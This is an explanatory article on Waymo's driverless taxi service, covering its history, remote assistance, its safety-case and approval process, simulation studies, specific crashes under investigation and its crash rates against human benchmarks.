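# Waymo: driverless taxis, the evidence on their safety, and the dispute over deploying them

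## From Google research project to a taxi service without drivers

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars and runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. It began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and carried passengers in 15 US cities. A customer hails a car with a phone app, the car arrives empty, and software does all the driving. Waymo calls its sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver, whichever vehicle they are in. By the company's figures, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but California barred them from freeways in November 2026.

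### The decision to remove the driver

The project started on freeways. According to Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world’s most trusted driver*, the team first set out to drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption in modified Toyota Priuses. Freeways seemed the easier place to begin because the car has to stay in its lane, hold its speed and not hit the car in front, according to *Waymo*, a short history by X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed the project.

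In the fall of 2012 the team lent the system to Google employees outside the project. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. Volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and then switched the system on. They had promised in writing to watch the road all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them. Everyone reported a less tiring commute, but over the following weeks their attention slipped. One volunteer turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop.

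Waymo later showed journalists footage of employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Dave (2017) in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Dave dates the filmed tests to 2013. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that such drivers struggle to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness." He added that a couple of days after a test user napped, the company gave up on features that needed a human to step in.

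Engineers call this the handoff problem. Waymo's 2015 post cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph a car covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds.

The Google trial changed the project's goal, but it is weak evidence about supervised driving in general. The company never published a count of the lapses, and the number of participants is unclear. X mentions a handful of commuters, while Fortune (2016) quoted Chris Urmson, then the project's director, as saying that 140 employees had tested the cars in various conditions. Waymo's account also does not describe any test of devices that keep drivers alert, such as the cameras that many carmakers now point at the driver's eyes.

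The engineering body SAE International defines the standard scale of driving automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise all the time. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, summarizes the standard as also requiring a Level 4 system to manage its own failures and come to a safe stop without help. Google's commuters had been using a Level 2 system, and the project now skipped Level 3 and aimed for Level 4.

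Passengers could not take over driving in the team's next prototype, the Firefly. The rounded two-seater, which the team designed in 2013, had no steering wheel or pedals, according to Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017). In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one through Austin, Texas, from a park to a doctor's office. X calls this the first fully self-driving trip on public roads.

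Tesla took the other route, selling driver assistance to car owners who supervise the software on ordinary roads, with the aim of improving it until nobody needs to supervise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes the company and points out that its "Full Self-Driving" product still requires constant human supervision. Tesla's approach brings in revenue and driving data from all over the country, and the driver can correct the software's mistakes if he or she is watching. Waymo has to own or manage its fleet and must make the system work in an area before anyone there can ride. The difference also affects how to read crash statistics, because a Level 2 crash rate reflects the software and its supervisor together, whereas Waymo's driverless record involves no such supervisor. Tesla has since begun running its own robotaxis and now competes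 with Waymo for the same business.

### From a pilot in Phoenix to 15 cities

The project left X in December 2016 and became Waymo, with Krafcik, a former Hyundai executive, in charge. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that a former Google engineer had brought trade secrets to the company. They settled a year later for Uber stock then worth about $245 million.

Residents of the Phoenix area began trying the cars in 2017. Waymo introduced paid rides in Chrysler minivans in December 2018, most of them still with a Waymo employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the area.

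Waymo had expected to grow much faster. In March 2018 it announced a plan with Jaguar Land Rover to build up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars in the first two years of production, and said they could serve a million trips a day. More than eight years later, its whole fleet was a fifth of the planned 20,000, and in February 2026 it was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week.

Krafcik stepped down in 2021. Tekedra Mawakana, who had been chief operating officer, and Dmitri Dolgov, an engineer from the original Google team, have run the company as co-chief executives since then. In 2023 they laid off about 200 people and paused work on self-driving trucks to concentrate on taxis. That August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether driverless cars may carry passengers, voted to let Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. By the end of the year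 its main rival there, General Motors' Cruise, had stopped operating. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, bringing its total to five cities. It had added ten more by October 2026.

### How a ride works

The cars sense the road with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture by day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves; it shows less detail but measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Cameras capture color and text, which the car needs for traffic lights and signs. Each sensor fails in different conditions, so the others provide some protection when one performs badly. Tesla relies on cameras alone, which are much cheaper.

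Waymo also maps an area before it offers rides there. The map shows lanes, curbs, crosswalks and signals, and the car compares it with live sensor data to determine its position more precisely than satellite navigation can. If the street has changed since Waymo mapped it, the car has to rely on its sensors.

Neural networks trained on large amounts of recorded driving turn the sensor data into a list of objects, such as pedestrians, cyclists, cones and parked trucks. Other learned models predict what each moving object may do over the next few seconds. They generally give several possible paths with a probability for each, since a cyclist coming up behind a parked truck might brake or swing out into the lane. The planning software then compares possible courses for the car against those predictions, the traffic rules and the route, chooses one, and repeats the process many times a second.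 Backup computers, steering and brakes take over if a main component breaks, because at Level 4 there is nobody in the car to do so.

All of this holds only inside the operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. A service can cover a city's streets but not its freeways. When Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere in November 2026, it had allowed its cars onto freeways in only five of its 13 US operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

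Waymo opens new areas in stages. People first drive the cars to map the streets. The software then drives with a trained specialist at the wheel, and later without one. The driverless cars carry only employees at first, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. Waymo adds freeways late. In August 2026 it described driverless freeway testing in Dallas as the final step before offering those routes to the public. Google began in the opposite order, with freeways first. A freeway is simple for a car with a human ready to take over, but a driverless car that can't handle a situation there may stop in a lane where traffic is moving at 65 mph.

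Waymo now moves through the stages quickly. On July 8, 2026, it said that it would soon take the specialists out of its cars in San Diego and Tampa, among other cities. By October 14, anyone in those two cities could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In Phoenix, more than three years had passed between the first public trial and driverless rides for everyone.

### Remote assistance

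When a Waymo car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an odd road closure, it can send a question to a person in an operations center. Waymo described this arrangement in a letter dated February 17, 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the letter along with replies from other companies. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written to seven developers of self-driving vehicles.

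According to the letter, remote assistance staff answer specific requests and then return to a common pool, rather than watching particular cars. They may be asked to check whether a car is clean or to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waits while they respond, and its software may reject their answer. The software alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, and staff cannot steer or brake the car. The one exception is that a specially trained team in the United States can prompt a car stopped on a high-speed road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, may drive a car at up to 10 mph.

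About 70 people were on duty worldwide at any one time, half of them in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares that number with 3,000 cars and more than four million miles a week. That is roughly 43 cars per person, or 340 miles of driving for each hour a person works, so these people seem unlikely to be driving the cars in secret. Human Progress, reposting an article from the newsletter Understanding AI, called the number of people surprisingly small.

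All seven companies refused to say how often their cars ask for help, and Senator Markey's report argued that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without that number. Waymo replied that the number of requests is not material, since its software resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. The report also objected that half of Waymo's remote staff need no US driver's license, and that signals take longer to reach the Philippines (a median of 250 milliseconds one way, against 150 within the United States). The delay matters less than the report suggests, because the warning about latency comes from research on remote driving, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. The licensing objection is stronger, because some of the questions depend on American traffic law, although Waymo says that it trains its overseas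 staff in local road rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked federal regulators to investigate the use of remote helpers across the industry.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) documents an incident in Texas on January 12, 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading students. Other vehicles went past the bus. The car then queried a remote agent about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car illegally drove past the bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The car's software could have rejected the agent's answer but did not.

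Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, goes further than Markey. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he suggests that the cars arguably drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever they request help, which would make the remote agent a driver under the standard. That seems a stretch for most requests, because a Level 2 supervisor has to watch the road and be ready to intervene, and Waymo's agents do neither. But when a car stays stationary until an agent tells it whether it may legally proceed, the agent is much closer to driving than Waymo's description implies.

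Data reported under California's rules have since supplied part of the missing number. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the CPUC's data for the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The figure is an imperfect measure of how much the cars depend on people, because it leaves out requests for help sent while a car is moving. It may also include stops that would have ended without help. Waymo told the CPUC that nobody can be certain the assistance was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop. Even so, the rate is far too low for people to be doing the driving, though it still amounts to more than 1,700 assisted stops a day in California alone.

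### Size, money and plans in late 2026

Counts of Waymo's territory vary because some count cities and others count operating areas. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the number of cities at 14 in early September, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) gave 15 in October. The November figure of 13 counts operating areas, which can include several cities, as the Bay Area does. Waymo can also have permission to operate in an area before it offers service there. In August, California regulators approved an expansion across 18 counties, but Waymo said it would move into the new territory gradually.

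By Hubbard's count, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, its busiest month there and 50% more than in September 2025. Its total for all cities was just over 400,000 a week in February, before most of the year's openings, and is presumably well above that now. But California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third while miles driven rose 18%, and 47.9% of those miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including that the fleet has grown faster than demand and that Waymo is preparing cars for new territory, but the data are not enough to tell which apply.

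Waymo intends to add cars much faster. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Part of the money will come from a $5 billion loan it took out in October from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, on top of a $16 billion round of equity funding. Waymo and Jaguar announced the same figure of 20,000 in 2018. This time Waymo already runs a large service, but it would have to add about 16,000 cars in little more than 14 months.

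The new cars will be of different makes. The Ojai, an electric van, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Waymo is also testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5, for now with a specialist at the wheel.

Abroad, Waymo has announced plans for London, Tokyo, Singapore, Canada and Munich, most of which are at an early stage. In Tokyo, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO have been driving Waymo's cars manually to map the city. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described the first work in Germany as mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel.

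## How Waymo decides that a software version is safe enough

When Waymo adds a city, a vehicle or a major software update, its managers must first decide whether that combination of hardware and software may drive there without a human. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gave an early public account of how they decide. It came out in October 2020, when driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix. By then Waymo's software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles were rider-only, with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Human drivers in the United States cover about 74 million miles for each death, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Waymo's driverless record was a thousandth of that distance,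 far too short to show whether its cars would kill fewer people, so the company had to rely on predictions.

Waymo's own standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition allows for some crashes but sets no numerical limit, so somebody has to choose one.

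Waymo defends its choices in a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Other industries were writing safety cases long before self-driving cars existed, often after disasters. In its own, Waymo explains its test methods and examines whether they are good enough to support a decision to deploy.

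### From hazards to approval

Waymo begins work on a release by listing hazards in three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioral hazards come from the driving, such as passing too close to other road users. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Waymo then sets acceptance criteria, with a target for each, before the evaluation starts. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria in current use. The table groups them by the kind of problem they are meant to catch.

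| Problem | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the design | System safety | Causes of failure and foreseeable misuse, by probability and worst plausible harm |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the damage that would follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
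| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| | Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Obstructive or illegal driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, including near fast roads |
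| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in service |
| Problems that emerge late | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low," with deadlines for resolving them |
| | Field safety | Incidents in service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

Waymo does not combine the results into a single score, because it has no reliable way to put a security flaw and a crash rate on the same scale. No criterion formally outranks the others, and the company says one failing indicator rarely decides whether a version is released. A single event can still block a release, and has done so before.

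Each test method has an owner, who writes a report on the release and presents it. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the decision. The board also sets the terms of a release: the conditions in which the cars may drive, the maximum mileage for the fleet, how that mileage is divided among cities, and how quickly the new version is rolled out across the fleet. If the board is less sure of the software in heavy rain, for example, it can allow fewer miles in a rainy city than in a dry one.

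After a version is released, staff compare its performance with the predictions the board relied on and use the results to refine the targets for later versions. Engineers are on call at all hours and can take some or all of the cars out of service.

### Simulation and the Chandler crashes

Much of the evidence about crashes comes from simulation, which Waymo uses in two ways. It can run new software through recordings of past drives, covering millions of miles a day. Or it can let the software drive on public roads with a specialist at the wheel, and simulate only what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over.

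*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings, and computes the path the software would have taken. It then checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap does not always mean there would have been a crash. If the simulated car brakes, the recorded car behind may drive through it, because the recorded path does not change in response. Waymo therefore substitutes a model of how the driver behind would have responded, and the predicted crash rate depends partly on how realistic that model is.

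In 2021 Waymo simulated how its vehicles would have driven in past fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They could reconstruct 72 that involved a passenger vehicle and fell within Waymo's operating domain. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human-driven vehicle with a simulated Waymo.

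In 52 of these simulations, the Waymo replaced the vehicle whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three (8%), another car still hit it from behind. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the less severe crashes all happened at intersections where someone turned across the car's path, and the software did not need to brake hard in the vast majority of the 39 simulations.

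The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Many of the drivers who start fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or running a red light, and software that obeys the law avoids such crashes almost by definition. Webb and colleagues had already conceded that the safety of automated cars would not be in question if the only test were beating human drivers at their worst. The 39 responder simulations are more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. But all 91 simulations are based on crashes that humans failed to avoid, so they cannot include a crash that the software would cause and a human would easily prevent. Scanlon and colleagues also caution that they worked from police reports and that the outcomes might vary if they repeated the simulations.

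### The reference driver

Waymo tests how well its software handles emergencies by comparing it with a reference driver, a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the hazard. The established version, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), mainly predicts when such a person would react. Matching this model is harder than matching average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone.

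*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes an evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix that used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. The software's score rises when it avoids a crash that the reference driver would have had, or has a milder one, and falls when it does worse. Waymo sets a separate minimum score for each group of scenarios.

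An important limitation of NIEON, the reference driver, is that it starts with the speed and position the Waymo had when the conflict began. The comparison therefore measures the reaction to an emergency but not the driving that led up to it. In an example from the 2022 paper, one software release braked earlier than its predecessor and had more simulated collisions as a result. The increase was only one collision when measured against NIEON, because the car's new behavior also changed when NIEON began to react. Waymo's engineers noticed the change by examining the scenarios in detail, but the relative score alone could have hidden it.

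In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. The simulated driver predicts a range of possible paths for the other vehicle, and at first assumes that the vehicle will follow the rules of the road. As the driver's current plan looks worse, a quantity called surprise builds up. When it reaches a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan, which may be to brake, swerve or both. In one run, when the car ahead braked sharply, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, 0.6 seconds to decide, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake pedal.

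The researchers tuned the model by hand to match human behavior in two situations, one in which a car ahead brakes and one in which an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car scenario, most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs.

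These are good results, but each situation involved only one other vehicle, and none involved a pedestrian. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger, which NIEON could not do. But the paper's comparisons with human drivers all concern emergencies that another vehicle had already started. Waymo has released the research code under a noncommercial license, so academics can test the model.

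### The Santa Monica crash

Waymo made a comparison of this kind publicly after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company said that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model.

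The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the 17 mph figure. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner. The girl got out of the last of five cars waiting in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo, behind a large SUV. She fell when it hit her, then walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB didn't give a speed at impact or estimate what a human driver would have done, so the figures of 6 and 14 mph come only from Waymo.

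The two impact speeds are at least consistent with each other. If both drivers brake hard, at 0.8 g, reacting about a quarter of a second sooner cuts the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph. The lower speed would have mattered to the girl, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

But the comparison probably takes the approach speed for granted. If Waymo used NIEON, the imaginary human was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off before any emergency arose, or taken a different route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

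Some arithmetic supports him. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, and the distance it needs to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15², or 225. So a Waymo going 15 mph, at the same distance from the girl and with the same reaction time, would have stopped before it reached her. The limit at the scene was 25 mph, but the car was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo's engineers knew about this kind of precaution. Favarò and colleagues (2023) give limiting a car's speed where something blocks its view as an example of a safety measure.

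The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, is also examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Its investigation extends to whether Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit around schools. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. Waymo's model is good evidence that the software braked faster than a person would have from the same position, but it cannot show that a careful driver would have been going that fast.

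### Who checks the results

Outsiders can see how Waymo's approval process works but not what a release must achieve to pass. Webb and colleagues called the test scenarios and metrics proprietary, and Favarò and colleagues (2025) left out all targets. The 2023 paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but doesn't include the case itself. Readers cannot tell from these papers whether a given release passed comfortably or barely. People outside the test teams write and review the safety case, but the reviewers are still internal to Waymo.

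Waymo replies that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum scores. That explains why there is no common threshold, but not why Waymo keeps its own targets private. Waymo also says that publishing its methods invites criticism and reduces the suspicion that a safety case contains only good news. Its *Safe to Deploy* claims that no other company in the field had published as much detail about its safety processes. In 2021 Waymo proposed starting federal regulation by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases, which would have left the same problem in place.

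Crash rates after deployment provide a check on the predictions. But IIHS, a safety research institute funded by insurers, notes that the mileage used to calculate those rates comes from Waymo's own reports, and that no national rule requires companies to disclose their mileage.

In *Quick Look at Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman objects to the standard itself. He argues that the absence of unreasonable risk means only that a product is not dangerous enough to recall, and compares this to calling food nontoxic when people want to know whether it is edible. Waymo's stated process goes further, since it also reviews traffic violations and cars that block the road, but nobody outside the company can see the targets that determine whether it goes further in practice.

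### Fewer crashes and negligent driving

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, agree that automated cars should do less harm than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They worry that the cars could shift risk onto particular groups. For example, road deaths could fall by half while every person harmed was a child getting on or off a school bus. They also worry about negligence. Pedestrian deaths could fall by 90%, but cars that roll through stop signs could cause all the rest. Judged by average harm alone, both outcomes would look like successes. A good driving record does not excuse a human who runs a red light, and Koopman (2024) holds software to the same rule.

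Averages can also mislead because the same software drives every car. Koopman and Widen point out that a bad update or a large power outage could cause many serious crashes at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent events would not account for this risk.

Favarò and colleagues (2025) say that Waymo assesses both average harm and conduct in individual events, and that the choice between them is a false one. Waymo's criteria include separate reviews for traffic law and for vulnerable road users, which answers much of the objection in principle. But the Safety Board uses judgment to weigh the criteria, and Waymo has not said how many violations of a given kind would stop a release.

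A low overall crash rate does not settle an investigation into one specific behavior, such as illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo's cars have done this several times, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles over such violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

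Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to borrow the method. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. Developers could easily adopt much of Waymo's procedure, including setting targets before testing, making someone responsible for each method, releasing in stages and keeping the ability to stop. A developer that sets and checks its own targets would also have the same conflict of interest as Waymo.

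The argument at the center of a safety case is harder to transfer to general-purpose AI models, because it covers a specific use in a specific environment. Waymo can keep a release off freeways or out of fog, and limit the miles it drives. People use a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer never tested, and some want to use it to do harm. Koopman raises both problems for autonomous systems in general, saying that someone has to prevent deliberate abuse and someone has to take charge when the system leaves the environment it was built for.

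Waymo can also compare its cars with people, using crashes per mile and the reactions of an attentive driver. AI developers can compare their models' error rates with people's on some tasks, such as writing software or answering medical questions. But AI models have no equivalent of the mile that covers everything they do, and a low error rate on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how often a model would help someone trying to misuse it.

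## How often the cars crash compared with human drivers

Waymo measures its safety record in crashes per million rider-only miles and compares that rate with the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates. It is difficult to ensure that both rates include the same kinds of crash.

### Why takeovers fell out of use as a measure

While companies were testing cars with safety drivers, the usual measure was the disengagement, in which the driver took over from the software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report these. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, explain that the DMV never defined the term precisely enough for companies to report consistently, and that the requirement ended once a company moved from testing to commercial service. Disengagements also don't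 measure harm, and a cautious safety driver who takes over early makes the software look worse. A car with nobody at the wheel has no disengagements of this kind.

Early crash counts for autonomous cars are hard to compare with those for human drivers, because California made the companies report any damage, however slight, while human drivers report few of their minor scrapes to anyone. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers test cars between 2014 and 2017 and gives an average of 42,017 miles between crashes, about a twelfth of the roughly 500,000 for conventional cars.

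### The calculation

Waymo's crash counts come from reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Until a June 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold, the order covered incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. To avoid comparing scrapes with collisions, Waymo focuses on outcomes that can be identified in both these reports and human drivers' crash records: an injury to anyone, a serious injury or death, and an airbag deployment.

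Crash rates for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares these rates with Waymo's over its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo now updates the results on a public data hub.

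The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figure is the number of Waymos in crashes, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

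NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. Finally, it weights the benchmark by location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If Waymo did 80% of its driving where humans have five injury crashes per million miles and 20% where they have two, the benchmark would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2, or 4.4 injury crashes per million miles.

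By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.91. Over that distance, Waymo's rate amounts to about 157 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 863 expected of human drivers.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls to about 2.66 and the expected number of crashes to about 587. That lowers the reduction to 73% and the number of crashes avoided from about 700 to 430. The corrected figure is probably more accurate, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury, while human drivers may not report minor injuries to the police. But the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are a useful check because Waymo applies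 no correction to them, and its cars were in 82% fewer of those.

The next update covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Injury crashes were still 82% less frequent than the human benchmark (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent (about three against an expected 58). Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, where the benchmark implies about 160. These figures are approximate because Waymo may revise older data, but there is no sign in them that the safety record worsened as the fleet grew that spring.

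The quarterly figure matters because the totals combine years of driving by different software versions. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that each release can change the risk, so an insurer cannot treat Waymo's 2023 and 2024 software as the same driver. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

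### The insurance institute's check

IIHS, the insurer-funded research institute, also adjusted for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from the automated cars' total the crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The three researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and dropping those that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes left 736. The researchers then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They settled most cases when two of the three agreed, and kept the doubtful ones. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had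 covered about 50 million miles.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The table gives Waymo's rate per million miles, then the human rate.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's data to June 2026 | Injury crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
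|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v 1.95 (−71%) | 0.25 v 1.33 (−81%) | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 v 6.71 (−90%) | 0.31 v 1.27 (−76%) | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 v 2.49 (−65%) | 0.39 v 1.73 (−77%) | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) |
| Austin | 0.52 v 3.25 (−84%) | 0 v 1.42 | 3.60 v 3.48 (+3%) |
| All areas | 0.67 v 3.77 (−82%) | 0.28 v 1.49 (−81%) | 1.28 v 4.06 (−68%) |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds the Austin result to 4% more crashes, but this means very little because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

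Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and IIHS only 35%, partly because the two figures cover different crashes. Waymo's figure covers injury crashes, for which IIHS found a 76% reduction, while the 35% also includes fender-benders. Police in the Bay Area may record few of these minor crashes, which would make the human total too low and understate Waymo's advantage. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the IIHS data for San Francisco, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix, where Arizona's lower damage threshold brings in more minor crashes.

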